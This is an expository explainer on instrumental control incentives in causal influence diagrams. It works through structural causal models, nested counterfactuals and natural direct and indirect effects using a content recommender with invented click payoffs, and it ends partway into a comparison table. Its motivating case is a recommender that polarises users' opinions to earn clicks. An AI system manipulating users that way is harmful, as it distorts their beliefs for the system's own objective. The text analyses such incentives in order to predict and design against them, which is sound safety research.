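# Instrumental control incentives: when a decision pays off through its effect on a given variable

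## Decisions, causes and utility in one model

A decision problem has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when an optimal decision-maker's expected utility depends on how its decision influences that variable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term as part of a method for predicting how a machine learning system will behave from the objective its designers give it. One of the paper's two main examples is a content recommender, a program that selects posts for a user with the objective of getting clicks. The posts can change the user's beliefs as well as earn clicks. Does the recommender change beliefs in order to earn clicks, or do beliefs change as a by-product of posts that would have earned the clicks anyway?

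The suspicion behind the example is that users with extreme views may be easier to predict, and that a recommender that predicts a user well can pick posts that collect more clicks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) traces this worry to several earlier works on social media. There is also experimental evidence that a feed can change both opinions and engagement. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on engagement and moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of attitudes to policy and current news. Partisanship and affective polarisation (the gap in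 warmth towards the two parties) did not change detectably, and switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people already used to it. The experiment does not show whether the shift in opinions contributed to the rise in engagement, because the researchers randomised the feed and not the opinions.

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the general difficulty as knowing whether an agent wants to control a variable it can already influence. Observing the influence is not enough to tell, because the answer depends on what the clicks would have been if the posts, or the beliefs, had been different. Working that out requires a causal model that includes a decision and a goal.

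### Variables, functions and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a function from its direct causes and its own random input, called an exogenous variable. The exogenous variables represent outside influences on the system and are the model's only source of randomness, so fixing their values determines every other variable. In the version Everitt and colleagues use, the exogenous variables are independent of one another and no variable causes itself, even indirectly. One can draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables whose functions take it as an input.

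A thought experiment in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) illustrates what an exogenous variable does. Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three political articles, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their histories are identical to the recommender, but Alice is more likely to engage with other political content. The paper therefore adds an exogenous variable for user opinions that the recommender cannot observe.

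An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its function with a constant and leaving every other function alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the gas on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If an outside intervention sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because the change affects only variables further along the arrows.

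Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis that extends the 2021 paper, gives the example of a lawn sprinkler that is on half the time. If we see that the grass is healthy, the chance that the sprinkler is on rises to 90%, because healthy grass is evidence of watering. If someone transplants healthy grass onto the lawn, the chance stays at 50%, because the grass has no effect on the sprinkler.

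The potential response X_d is the value a variable X would take if an intervention set D to d. Suppose D is the kind of post a recommender shows and O is the user's opinion afterwards. Then O_political is the opinion the user would hold after political posts, and O_apolitical is the opinion the same user would hold after apolitical ones. Fixing the values of the exogenous variables determines both opinions, although nobody can observe both for one user on one occasion.

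### A decision without a function

The model also draws on decision analysis, where analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people choose well. These diagrams are graphs with special nodes for decisions and utilities. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to work out what a system will do if it is good at maximising its objective. Their causal influence diagram is a causal graph that includes these decision and utility nodes. An arrow into an ordinary node marks a direct cause. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the decision-maker observes the variable before choosing.

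Unlike the other variables, a decision has no function until the decision-maker adopts one. This function, called the policy, is the rule for choosing the decision from what is observed, and it may include a random element. The observed values on a given occasion are the decision context, written pa (for "parents", the nodes with arrows into the decision). With a policy added, the diagram and the functions and probabilities for its other nodes form an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and potential responses have their usual meaning. The model also gives the average utility of the policy π, written E_π[U]. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher average, and there may be more than one optimal policy.

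The definitions cover problems with a single decision, though a "decision" can be one prediction by a trained classifier or the choice of a whole strategy for a long sequence of moves.

Everitt and colleagues give the arrows a stricter causal meaning than the older literature did. An ordinary influence diagram shows what follows from adopting a policy, but not, in general, what would follow from intervening on some other variable. In an appendix, they compare two diagrams that give the same distribution of outcomes under every policy, although only one has an arrow from a variable X to the utility. If X does affect the utility, the diagram without the arrow omits the incentive to control X, and no comparison of policies would reveal the mistake.

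### The recommender in numbers

The following model adapts the recommender example of Everitt and colleagues, with invented numbers. The decision D is whether to show a user political or apolitical posts. The variable O is whether the user becomes polarised, and the utility U is the number of clicks. Arrows run from D to O, from O to U, and directly from D to U, because the posts shown affect clicks whatever the user's opinions are. The recommender observes nothing about the individual user, so the only decision context is the empty one.

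Political posts polarise a user with probability 0.8 and apolitical posts with probability 0.2. The clicks are as follows.

**Payoff table A**

| | User polarised | User not polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 10 | 4 |
| Apolitical posts | 3 | 6 |

Each kind of post has an expected number of clicks, found by weighting the two entries in its row by their probabilities:

- Political posts: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8
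- Apolitical posts: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4

A policy may also randomise. If it shows political posts with probability p, its expected utility is 8.8p + 5.4(1 − p), or 5.4 + 3.4p, which is largest when p is 1. Always showing political posts is therefore the only optimal policy, and 80% of users end up polarised under it.

The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 do not yet amount to a structural causal model, which needs a function for O and an exogenous variable to feed it. One way to supply them is to let the exogenous variable sort users into groups:

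| Group | Share of users | Clicks if shown political posts | Clicks if shown apolitical posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised by either kind of post | 0.2 | 10 | 3 |
| Polarised by political posts only | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Polarised by neither | 0.2 | 4 | 6 |

Averaging down the columns gives 8.8 and 5.4 again. But other groupings fit equally well. For example, 80% of users might be polarised only by political posts, and the other 20% only by apolitical posts. The polarisation rates and the expected clicks are unchanged, but the two versions differ about individuals. If political posts have polarised a user, the chance that apolitical posts would have done the same is one in four (0.2 out of 0.8) in the first version and zero in the second. Carey uses the sprinkler to make the general point that models can give the same result for every intervention and still differ in their counterfactuals,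 the claims about what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome is known.

Suppose the first grouping is right and the recommender observes each user's group. It then has three decision contexts, and a policy must specify a choice in each. The best policy still shows political posts to the first two groups, but it shows apolitical posts to the users whom nothing polarises, because they click 6 times on apolitical posts and only 4 times on political ones. Expected clicks rise from 8.8 to 9.2. What the decision-maker observes can therefore affect which decision is optimal, and so which incentives are present. In the basic example the recommender observes nothing, and its best policy is still to show everyone political posts.

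### One total, several explanations

Political posts bring in 3.4 more clicks than apolitical ones. A difference of this kind reflects what Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) calls the total effect of the posts. Pearl considers it the easiest causal relationship to interpret, define and estimate, since a randomised experiment measures it, but points out that investigators often want to know something else. One of his examples is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so a modest total effect could hide a harmful direct effect and a protective indirect one.

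We also can't tell from the recommender's 3.4 clicks which causal path produced them. The table below compares payoff table A with two other sets of payoffs, keeping the polarisation probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2 throughout. Clicks depend only on the posts in the second row and only on the user's opinion in the third, where the entries are rounded.

| Clicks depend on | Political, polarised | Political, not polarised | Apolitical, polarised | Apolitical, not polarised | Expected, political | Expected, apolitical |
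|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and opinion (table A) | 10 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Posts only | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Opinion only | 9.93 | 4.27 | 9.93 | 4.27 | 8.8 | 5.4 |

The optimal policy and the share of users it polarises are the same in every row. An experimenter who randomised the posts and counted only the clicks could not tell the rows apart. The rows differ in how much of the policy's advantage comes from polarising users. If users' opinions never changed, the policy would keep its whole advantage when clicks depend only on posts and lose all of it when clicks depend only on opinion.

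Table A is a mixed case and is hard to divide into parts. Polarisation adds 6 clicks for a user who is looking at political posts and removes 3 for a user who is looking at apolitical ones, so a change of opinion has no fixed effect on clicks that one could subtract from the total. To find the part of the advantage that comes through opinions, one has to keep the political posts on the screen and give each user the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced. No choice of posts produces this combination, and expressing it requires a nested counterfactual.

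## The effect of a decision through one variable

A nested counterfactual is a potential response to an intervention that sets a variable to the value of another potential response. In the recommender example, O_d is the opinion a user would hold after seeing posts d. U_{O_d} is the number of clicks the user would make with that opinion if shown the recommender's actual posts. The difference between U_{O_d} and the actual clicks U is the part of the decision's effect on clicks that comes from changing the user's opinion.

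### Evaluating a nested counterfactual

Everitt and colleagues define the quantity separately for each setting ε of the exogenous variables:

U_{O_d}(ε) = U_o(ε), where o = O_d(ε)

Suppose the recommender follows its optimal policy in table A and shows political posts, and let d be apolitical posts. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Fix the exogenous variables, which settles what group the user belongs to.
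2. Set the decision to apolitical posts and compute the user's opinion. Keep this opinion and discard everything else.
3. Put the political posts back, and set the user's opinion to the value from step 2.
4. Compute the clicks.

The table below does this for each of the three groups of users in the first version of the model.

| Group | Share of users | Opinion after political posts | Opinion after apolitical posts | U | U_{O_d} |
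|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised by either kind of post | 0.2 | Polarised | Polarised | 10 | 10 |
| Polarised by political posts only | 0.6 | Polarised | Not polarised | 10 | 4 |
| Polarised by neither | 0.2 | Not polarised | Not polarised | 4 | 4 |

Weighting the last two columns by the shares of users gives an average of 8.8 clicks for U and 5.2 for U_{O_d}. The recommender would therefore lose 3.6 clicks per user if it kept showing political posts but users had the opinions that apolitical posts would have given them. The whole loss comes from the middle group, the only users whose opinions depend on which posts they see.

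We can also compute the average without the groups. Apolitical posts polarise 20% of users, so we weight the payoffs of political posts for polarised and unpolarised users by 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. This works because a user's group affects clicks only through the user's opinion. For the same reason, the average is unchanged under the other grouping, in which 80% of users are polarised only by political posts and 20% only by apolitical ones. The larger group loses 6 clicks per user and the smaller group gains 6, so the average change is again −4.8 + 1.2 = −3.6.

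The same construction applies whenever a decision affects an outcome in more than one way. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) use the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. If the lecture stays offline, the nested counterfactual is how students would perform on the test if they attended as they would with the lecture online, but had no online lecture to watch.

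### Twin graphs

A twin graph shows the calculation in one diagram. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021), which credits the method to Balke and Pearl (1994), describes duplicating the causal model and connecting each variable in the duplicate to the original's exogenous variable instead of a new one. One copy represents what happens and the other what would have happened, and both use the same random inputs.

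For the recommender, the first copy contains the actual posts D, the opinion O and the clicks U. The second contains the alternative posts d, the opinion O_d and the clicks U_{O_d}. One exogenous variable feeds both O and O_d, and another feeds both U and U_{O_d}. The nested counterfactual requires one change, which is that the arrow from the posts to U_{O_d} starts at D in the first copy instead of at d. The clicks in the second copy then depend on the actual posts and the counterfactual opinion.

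The copies must share their random inputs. Suppose it rains on half of all days, users click 8 times on rainy days and 4 times on dry ones, and the recommender can see that it is raining. Its posts don't affect the weather, so it would still be raining if the recommender had shown other posts, and expected clicks stay at 8. If the second copy drew its weather independently, that weather would be dry half the time and expected clicks would fall to 6. The recommender would then wrongly appear to gain 2 clicks by influencing the weather.

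Twin graphs also make some calculations easier. Exogenous variables that start out independent usually become dependent once we learn part of what actually happened, and a calculation by hand must then track their full joint distribution. In a twin graph, one can enter the observed facts in one copy and the intervention in the other, then run a standard algorithm for updating probabilities.

The two copies describe situations that nobody can observe together, so some of the assumptions connecting them cannot be tested. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026), which studies twin graphs in a programming language for probabilistic logic, makes this point about the assumption that the exogenous variables are independent. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) discusses an alternative kind of model in which the modeller chooses which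 variables stay the same in both worlds, and argues that no choice is right in every context. In Everitt and colleagues' models, the shared variables are always the exogenous ones, but the modeller still has to decide what those variables are and how they enter each function.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

The fall from 8.8 to 5.2 clicks is an example of what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect. Everitt and colleagues state that an instrumental control incentive on X corresponds to a natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through X, under every optimal policy.

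The idea comes from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, considered how to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable, and showed that the most common method, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can give biased answers. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, set out the 1992 definition of a "pure direct effect" and applied it to smoking, high blood pressure and heart attacks. The pure direct effect of smoking is the difference between a person's outcome if they smoked but had the blood pressure they would have had as a non-smoker, and their outcome if they did not smoke. Pearl adopted the definition in 2001 and changed "pure" to "natural".

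Pearl uses "natural" to distinguish these effects from controlled ones, and explains the difference with a drug that causes headaches. Patients on the drug tend to take aspirin, which may alter the course of the disease or change how well the drug works. An experimenter could give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare those who take the drug with those who do not. This gives a controlled direct effect, and there is one for each dose. For the natural direct effect, each patient instead takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug, which varies from patient to patient. Pearl argues that a manufacturer planning to stop the drug from causing headaches needs the natural direct effect, because people would still take aspirin for other reasons.

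To find the natural indirect effect, one withholds the drug and gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken if given the drug. This effect has no controlled version. Fixing the aspirin dose blocks the path through aspirin and leaves the direct one, but the direct path from drug to disease contains no variable that one could fix to block it. For this reason, writers had thought that indirect effects had no operational meaning. Pearl's reply includes the case of a firm that bluffs a competitor into believing it has made a certain decision. The competitor reacts to the supposed decision while the firm carries on as before, and the firm's resulting gain or loss is a natural indirect effect.

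In table A, we can combine either kind of post with the opinions that either kind would have produced. This gives four values for the expected clicks.

| | Opinions as after political posts | Opinions as after apolitical posts |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts shown | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Apolitical posts shown | 3.6 | 5.4 |

A recommender can achieve 8.8 or 5.4 by choosing its posts. The other two values are averages of nested counterfactuals. The new one, 3.6, comes from weighting the payoffs for apolitical posts by the polarisation that political posts cause: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6. The effects of switching from political to apolitical posts are then:

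- Total effect, where posts and opinions both change: 5.4 − 8.8 = −3.4
- Natural direct effect, where only the posts change: 3.6 − 8.8 = −5.2
- Natural indirect effect, where only the opinions change: 5.2 − 8.8 = −3.6

It is a coincidence of the invented payoffs that 5.2 and 3.6 appear both as numbers of clicks and as sizes of effects.

The direct effect of −5.2 is an average over two kinds of user. Switching to apolitical posts loses 7 clicks from a user who is polarised and stays so, and gains 2 from a user who is not polarised and stays that way. These are the controlled direct effects. Pearl shows that in a simple model like this one, the natural direct effect is their average, weighted by how common each state of the mediator is under the reference decision, which here is political posts. This gives 0.8 × (−7) + 0.2 × 2 = −5.2.

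### Why the two effects do not add up

The direct and indirect effects sum to −8.8, but the total effect is −3.4, so they are not two parts of one total. Switching to apolitical posts leaves 5.4 of the 8.8 clicks, whereas a total effect of −8.8 would leave none.

The direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total effect because polarisation adds 6 clicks under political posts but removes 3 under apolitical ones. Switching to apolitical posts lowers the share of polarised users by 0.6. The indirect effect is calculated with political posts still on the screen, so this fall counts as a loss of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 clicks. With apolitical posts on the screen, the same fall adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 clicks. The sum of the two effects is therefore too low by 3.6 + 1.8 = 5.4 clicks, which is the difference between −8.8 and −3.4.

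Pearl gives an identity that corrects for this. Let E(a, p) be the expected clicks when the posts are apolitical and users have the opinions that political posts would have produced, and likewise for the other three combinations. The total effect is E(a, a) − E(p, p). Adding and subtracting E(a, p) gives:

E(a, a) − E(p, p) = [E(a, p) − E(p, p)] − [E(a, p) − E(a, a)]

The expression E(a, p) − E(p, p) is the direct effect of switching from political to apolitical posts, −5.2. The expression E(a, p) − E(a, a) is an indirect effect for a switch in the opposite direction: the posts stay apolitical, and the opinions become those that political posts would have produced. Its value is 3.6 − 5.4 = −1.8. The total effect is therefore the direct effect minus the reverse indirect effect:

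−3.4 = −5.2 − (−1.8) = −5.2 + 1.8

Adding and subtracting E(p, a) also makes the total effect equal to the indirect effect minus the reverse direct effect, or −3.6 − (−0.2). Both identities split the total into two steps that each change one thing. Changing the posts before the opinions gives steps of −5.2 and +1.8, and changing the opinions first gives −3.6 and +0.2. The steps add up to the same total, but the amount credited to opinions depends on the order. In a linear model the order makes no difference, because reversing a switch only reverses the sign of each effect. The direct and indirect effects then sum to the total.

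The natural direct and indirect effects can also add up to less than the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Giving the drug helps this patient, but its natural direct effect is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug. If aspirin does nothing on its own either, the natural indirect effect is also zero. With treatment as the reference, however, a patient who keeps taking the drug but goes without aspirin, as an untreated patient would, loses the whole benefit. An instrumental control incentive concerns this loss, because treatment is the optimal decision for a doctor who wants the patient to recover.

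The same calculations separate the three sets of payoffs that an experiment on posts and clicks alone could not tell apart.

| Clicks depend on | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and opinion (table A) | −3.4 | −5.2 | −3.6 |
| Posts only | −3.4 | −3.4 | 0 |
| Opinion only | −3.4 | 0 | −3.4 |

In table A the indirect effect is slightly larger than the total effect, so it cannot be a share of the recommender's advantage. It measures how much the recommender would lose if its posts stayed the same but no longer affected opinions.

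### Paths through a variable and paths around it

The recommender's graph has one path through opinions and one that avoids them. In larger graphs, several paths may pass through the same variable, and Pearl defines a path-specific effect for any selection of them. The definition compares a new value of the cause with a reference value. One marks the arrows on the chosen paths and builds a modified model in which the cause has its new value and every variable keeps its own function and random input. A marked arrow passes on the value its starting variable takes in the modified model, while an unmarked arrow passes on the value its starting variable would have had under the reference value. The path-specific effect is the difference between the outcome in the modified model and the outcome under the reference value.

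To see how this works, suppose political posts also lead a user to join an online discussion group. Let W be 1 if the user joins and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 for political posts and 0 for apolitical ones. The opinion O is now a number measuring how strongly partisan the user is. To keep the example simple, nothing in it is random:

- W = D
- O = D + 2W
- U = 2 + D + 3W + 2O

Joining the group affects clicks through the user's opinion, because the discussions make the user more partisan. It also affects clicks without changing the user's opinion, because members post links to one another. With political posts, the user joins the group (W = 1), opinion O is 3 and the number of clicks U is 12. With apolitical posts, W and O are 0 and U is 2. Four paths account for the difference of 10 clicks.

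| Path from posts to clicks | Clicks carried | Removed in U_{O_d}? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts → clicks | 1 | No |
| Posts → group → clicks | 3 | No |
| Posts → opinion → clicks | 2 | Yes |
| Posts → group → opinion → clicks | 4 | Yes |

To evaluate U_{O_d} for apolitical posts, we first compute the opinion that such posts would produce. The user would not have joined the group, so W_d and O_d are both 0. We then keep the political posts and the user's membership in the group, and change only the opinion, which gives 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6 clicks. The effect through opinion is −6, the combined contribution of the two paths that pass through it. The user is therefore outside the group when we compute the opinion but inside it when we count the clicks.

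In terms of Pearl's definition, we have marked the arrows from posts to group and opinion, from group to opinion, and from opinion to clicks. The arrows from posts and group to clicks stay unmarked, so they carry the actual values of posts and group. The general rule for U_{X_d} is to mark every arrow on a path from the decision to X or from X to the utility. Variables between the decision and X then respond to the alternative decision, but only for computing X. Variables between X and the utility respond to the new value of X. All other inputs to the utility keep their actual values. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes natural effects in the same way, with the indirect effect covering all the pathways through the mediator and the direct effect covering the rest.

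Pearl's definition also allows marking only one of the paths through opinion. His own worked example corresponds to marking only the path from posts through group and opinion to clicks. The user's absence from the group then affects the opinion, but the political posts still influence it directly, so O is 1 and U is 8. The effect is −4, compared with −6 when both paths through opinion are marked. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates Pearl's definition for artificial agents and uses it to design training objectives that leave out chosen paths.

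A series of nested counterfactuals can also restore the paths one at a time. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) sets out such a series for a graph of this shape, with a mediator and a second variable that affects the outcome both through the mediator and around it. In the discussion-group example, the series starts with the 2 clicks that apolitical posts would get. Restoring the direct path from posts to clicks raises the number to 3, restoring the path from group to clicks raises it to 6, restoring the group's influence on opinion raises it to 10, and restoring the posts' own influence on opinion returns it to 12. U_{O_d} is the middle value, 6, where the paths around the opinion follow the actual decision and those through it follow the alternative. It is also the hardest value in the series to estimate from data, because W must behave as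 if the recommender had made both decisions at once.

Effects through different variables can overlap. If we set W, instead of O, to its value under apolitical posts, the user does not join the group, and O falls to 1 because the group affects opinion. The number of clicks is then 5, so the effect through the group is −7. Adding the −6 through opinion gives −13, which is larger in magnitude than the total effect of −10, even though the model is linear. Both effects include the 4 clicks carried by the path through both group and opinion. The direct path from posts to clicks carries 1 click, which is not included in either effect.

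## The definition, part by part

In the definition by Everitt and colleagues, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X in decision context pa if, for all optimal policies π*,

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

The right-hand side is the policy's average utility in that context, and the left-hand side is its average utility when X alone is set to the value it would have under decision d. If a diagram has several utility nodes, U is their sum.

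In table A, with apolitical posts as d, the left-hand side is the 5.2 clicks calculated above and the right-hand side is 8.8. The two differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. If clicks depend only on the posts, both sides are 8.8 and there is no incentive.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea without the formula in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They imagine an environment with two copies of the decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts in every other way. For the recommender, the first copy would shape the user's opinion and the second would put posts on the screen. X has an instrumental control incentive if the copy that acts only through X influences utility.

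### The context

To condition on the decision context, we average only over the settings of the exogenous variables that fit what the decision-maker observes.

The recommender that observes each user's group has three contexts, and the answer differs between them. In the table, d is always the kind of post the user does not see.

| Group observed | Share of users | Posts shown | U | U_{O_d} | Incentive on opinion? |
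|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised by either kind of post | 0.2 | Political | 10 | 10 | No |
| Polarised by political posts only | 0.6 | Political | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Polarised by neither | 0.2 | Apolitical | 6 | 6 | No |

The recommender cannot change the opinions of the users in the top and bottom rows, so the clicks it gets from them cannot depend on changing their opinions. A single yes or no for the whole problem would hide this, which is one reason to define the incentive for each context.

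The context pa must be one that can occur, meaning that its probability is above zero. Carey and colleagues state this condition in their 2020 version of the definition. The later wording omits it, but the condition is still necessary because an average over cases that never happen is undefined. An optimal policy could also prescribe any decision in such a context without losing utility.

### The expectation

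Both sides of the formula are averages, so effects on individual cases can cancel out. Suppose political posts polarise every user and apolitical posts polarise nobody. An unpolarised user clicks 8 times on political posts. Polarisation makes half of the users keener, adding 3 clicks each, and wears out the other half, removing 3 clicks each. Every user clicks 4 times on apolitical posts. The recommender cannot tell the two types of user apart.

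Political posts then get 11 clicks from keen users and 5 from weary ones, for an average of 8, which is more than 4. If users kept the opinions that apolitical posts would have given them, each would click 8 times on the political posts, so the average would still be 8. Because the two averages are equal, there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though each user's clicks would change by 3.

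If the recommender can observe the type, it still shows political posts to everyone, because 11 and 5 are both more than 4. But the comparison is now 11 against 8 for keen users and 5 against 8 for weary ones, so there is an incentive in both contexts. The incentive therefore depends on the recommender's information, even when its choices stay the same. This is reasonable because the concept concerns a decision-maker's reasons, and a recommender that cannot see the types has nothing to gain or lose, on average, from polarising people.

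Carey and colleagues define a related concept, the response incentive, case by case. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy reacts to changes in it, and a policy reacts if changing the variable would change the decision in at least one setting of the exogenous variables. If they had defined control incentives in the same way, a single user whose clicks changed would be enough to create one in the example above.

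Effects can also cancel across utilities. If polarising a user adds 2 units of advertising revenue and loses 2 units of subscription revenue, the total does not change, so there is no incentive on opinion. There would be an incentive if the recommender's objective were advertising revenue alone. The formula also does not account for changes in the spread of outcomes. In the example with two types, polarisation turns a certain 8 clicks into an even chance of 5 or 11, and a designer who wanted the recommender to avoid that gamble would have to build the preference into U.

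### The fixed policy

The same policy π* appears on both sides, so the decision-maker cannot adapt when X changes on the left-hand side. In table A, the recommender keeps showing political posts to an audience of which only 20% are polarised, and gets 5.2 clicks. If it could adapt, it would switch to apolitical posts and get 5.4, and the loss would be 3.4 clicks instead of 3.6.

The informal explanation by Farquhar and colleagues is looser than the formula about which values X can take. They say an agent has the incentive if it could achieve a different utility from that of the optimal policy by also setting X independently. Taken literally, that would let the agent pick any value for X. The formula allows only the values X_d that X would take in response to a decision the agent could actually make.

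*Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn and would like to control the weather. His decision doesn't affect the weather, so X_d equals X, the two sides of the formula are equal, and he has no instrumental control incentive on the weather. His wish to control it relates to value of control, which is a different quantity.

### The inequality

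The formula uses ≠ rather than <, so it does not specify whether the influence on X helps or hurts. Suppose political posts get 4 clicks from a polarised user and 10 from an unpolarised one, while apolitical posts get 3 clicks from either. The probabilities of polarisation are still 0.8 and 0.2.

- Political posts: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2
- Apolitical posts: 3
- Political posts with the opinions that apolitical posts would produce: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8

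Political posts are optimal, even though their polarising effect loses the recommender 3.6 clicks per user. The values 5.2 and 8.8 are swapped relative to table A, but they still differ, so there is still an instrumental control incentive on opinion. In everyday language, we would hardly call this an incentive to polarise users.

Carey and colleagues' 2020 explanation fits table A better than it fits this case. They write that, to a first approximation, a difference between U_{X_d} and U means that the agent can benefit from controlling X, or would lose utility if it lost the ability. Here, though, the recommender would gain clicks if it lost its effect on opinion. Any nonzero difference satisfies the formula, whether it is 0.001 clicks or 3.6, so the direction and strength of the incentive have to be read from the difference's sign and size.

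### All optimal policies

When several decisions tie for best, every optimal policy must satisfy the inequality. Suppose a recommender can show either a political series, which makes every user partisan, or a set of puzzles, which makes no user partisan. The clicks are as follows.

| | Partisan user | Non-partisan user |
|---|---|---|
| Political series | 10 | 2 |
| Puzzles | 10 | 10 |

The series makes users partisan and gets 10 clicks. The puzzles leave users non-partisan and also get 10. A policy that always shows the series depends heavily on its effect on opinion, since it would get only 2 clicks if users stayed non-partisan. A policy that always shows puzzles gets 10 clicks whatever users' opinions are. Because this policy is optimal and doesn't depend on its effect on opinion, there is no instrumental control incentive.

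The requirement suits the purpose of the definition, which is to predict what a system will do from its objective alone. If we know only that a recommender is optimal, we cannot tell whether its success depends on making people partisan. It might, since training could produce the policy that always shows the series. The absence of an incentive means that a system can reach the maximum without relying on X, but a given system may still rely on it.

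Near a tie, a small change in clicks can also create or remove the incentive. If the series gets 10.1 clicks from partisan users, it becomes the only optimal choice and there is an incentive on opinion. If it gets 9.9, the puzzles are optimal and there is no such incentive.

Policies that randomise also count, and they can remove an incentive. Suppose decisions a and b are both optimal and leave X at the same value, while an inferior decision c would change it. Giving X its value under c lowers utility by 4 when the decision is a and raises it by 4 when the decision is b. Any policy that always chooses a, or always chooses b, satisfies the inequality. Choosing between them with a fair coin does not, because the losses and gains average to zero, so there is no incentive. Whether the decision-maker can toss a fair coin depends on the model, because a policy's randomness comes from an exogenous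 variable attached to the decision. This variable has a finite number of possible values, and the modeller chooses their probabilities.

Whether there is an incentive can also depend on how we read the d in the formula, as one more change to the puzzle example shows. If partisan users click on puzzles 15 times instead of 10, both decisions still earn 10, because puzzles never make anyone partisan. But a policy of always showing puzzles would now earn more if users had the opinions that the series would give them, and a policy of always showing the series would earn less if users had the opinions that puzzles leave them with. Each policy therefore satisfies the inequality, but for a different d.

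### The alternative decision

The 2021 definition does not specify whether the inequality must hold for every d, for some d, or for a d chosen in advance. Farquhar and colleagues restated the definition in 2022 without specifying this either.

The definition cannot require the inequality to hold for every d. If d is the decision the policy already makes, X keeps its actual value and the two sides are equal. These finite models always have an optimal policy that does not randomise, and that policy would always fail the test, so no instrumental control incentive could exist.

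The inequality must therefore hold for some d, but there are two ways to order the requirements:

- For every optimal policy there is some d, which may differ from one policy to another.
- There is some d that works for every optimal policy.

These are not equivalent. Let D be 1 or 2, let X = D, and let the utility be 1 if the direct input from D matches X, and 0 otherwise. For example, someone picks one of two cafés, goes there and tells a friend to come. X is the café the friend goes to, and the utility is 1 if they meet. The friend always follows the message, so they always meet and every policy is optimal.

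| Policy | U | U_{X_1} | U_{X_2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always café 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always café 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If d may depend on the policy, there is an incentive on X, because we can compare always going to café 1 with d = 2, always going to café 2 with d = 1, and the coin toss with either. If the same d must be used for every optimal policy, there is no incentive, because d = 1 makes no difference to the policy of always going to café 1 and d = 2 makes no difference to always going to café 2.

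If d is itself one of the best decisions in the context, some optimal policy chooses d there, and giving X its value under d changes nothing for that policy. A single d that works for every optimal policy must therefore be suboptimal, so no such d exists when all decisions are equally good. If only one decision is optimal in the context, as in table A, the order makes no difference.

One reason to require a single d is that it may seem odd to speak of an incentive to control the friend's destination when the person does not care which café the friend goes to and no choice of café earns more than another. But whichever café the person picks, the plan works only because the message brings the friend to the same place. If the friend went where the other message would have led, they would miss each other. It would also be strange for the incentive to depend on a trivial preference. If café 1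 had slightly better coffee, worth 0.01, it would be the only optimal choice and both readings would give an incentive.

The written evidence also favours letting d depend on the policy. Carey and colleagues state the order of the quantifiers explicitly in 2020, requiring that for every optimal policy there exist a context and an alternative decision for which the expectations differ. The two copies of the decision also support this reading, since a copy influences utility under a given policy if some change to that copy would alter the utility. A proof in the 2021 paper uses the single value d = 0, but its model has only one optimal decision, so the proof is compatible with either order.

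From here on, an instrumental control incentive on X in context pa means that for every optimal policy π*, there is some decision d such that E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]. The decision d can differ between policies. Under this reading, there is an incentive on the friend's destination. There is also one on opinion in the puzzle example when partisan users click on puzzles 15 times. One of the optimal policies in that example never makes anybody partisan, but it still meets the condition because of the clicks it forgoes.

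### How the versions differ

The name and the wording changed over four years.

| Version | Name | Context | Alternative decision | Applies to |
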